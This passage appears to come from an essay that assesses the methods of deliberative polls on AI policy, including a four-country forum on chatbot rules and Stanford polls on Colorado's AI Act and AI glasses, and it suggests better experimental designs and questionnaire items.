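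The forum partly fills one row, because participants in the four countries deliberated separately and started with different opinions. On the seven proposals with percentages in the earlier table, the gap between the most and least favourable countries narrowed on five and widened on two. The most striking case was the proposal to let informed users do as they like with a chatbot, including romance, where support across the countries ranged from 25.7 to 37.6 per cent before the weekend and from 36.6 to 37.7 per cent afterwards.

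If deliberation improves moral judgment, groups that start with different opinions should converge. Chang and colleagues provide only a weak test of this, because their results come from a single forum whose organisers supplied the arguments in every country. A slant in the briefing could have moved all four countries together. On the romance proposal, almost all the convergence came from Germany and Spain. The Germans had begun well below their control group, so part of their rise may have been a return to a more typical score. For a proper test, organisers would have to deliberately form groups with different starting opinions within one country and have a different team brief some of them.

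Another poll, run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab on Colorado's AI Act, comes close to varying personal stakes. It had separate groups from Colorado and from across the United States. Coloradans have more at stake in the law, so comparing how opinions changed in the two groups might show whether self-interest affected the result. But the groups could differ in many other ways, such as how much local news about the law they had seen, and the Colorado group was very small.

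At the November 2025 forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab let participants choose whether to question a chatbot about the briefing. Those who did were probably more curious than the others from the start, which could explain any difference between the two groups. The lab could easily have measured how the extra information affected people's opinions by offering the chatbot to a random half of the participants.

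Some of these gaps could be filled without holding a new forum. The 2023 questionnaire covered proposals as well as beliefs, such as whether chatbots will make people less lonely. With each participant's answers, analysts could check whether those who agreed about the effects of chatbots also came to agree about the rules, roughly as the Deliberative Reason Index does. They could also look for single-peaked preferences where several proposals were competing answers to the same question.

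Filling the other gaps depends on what organisers do next. At the next Industry-Wide Forum, for example, the questionnaire could ask participants whether they think each proposal is right and, separately, whether they could accept it as fair. This would add a few minutes to the questionnaire, and Tom could then see how many of the people who supported a rule for his agent thought it was right.
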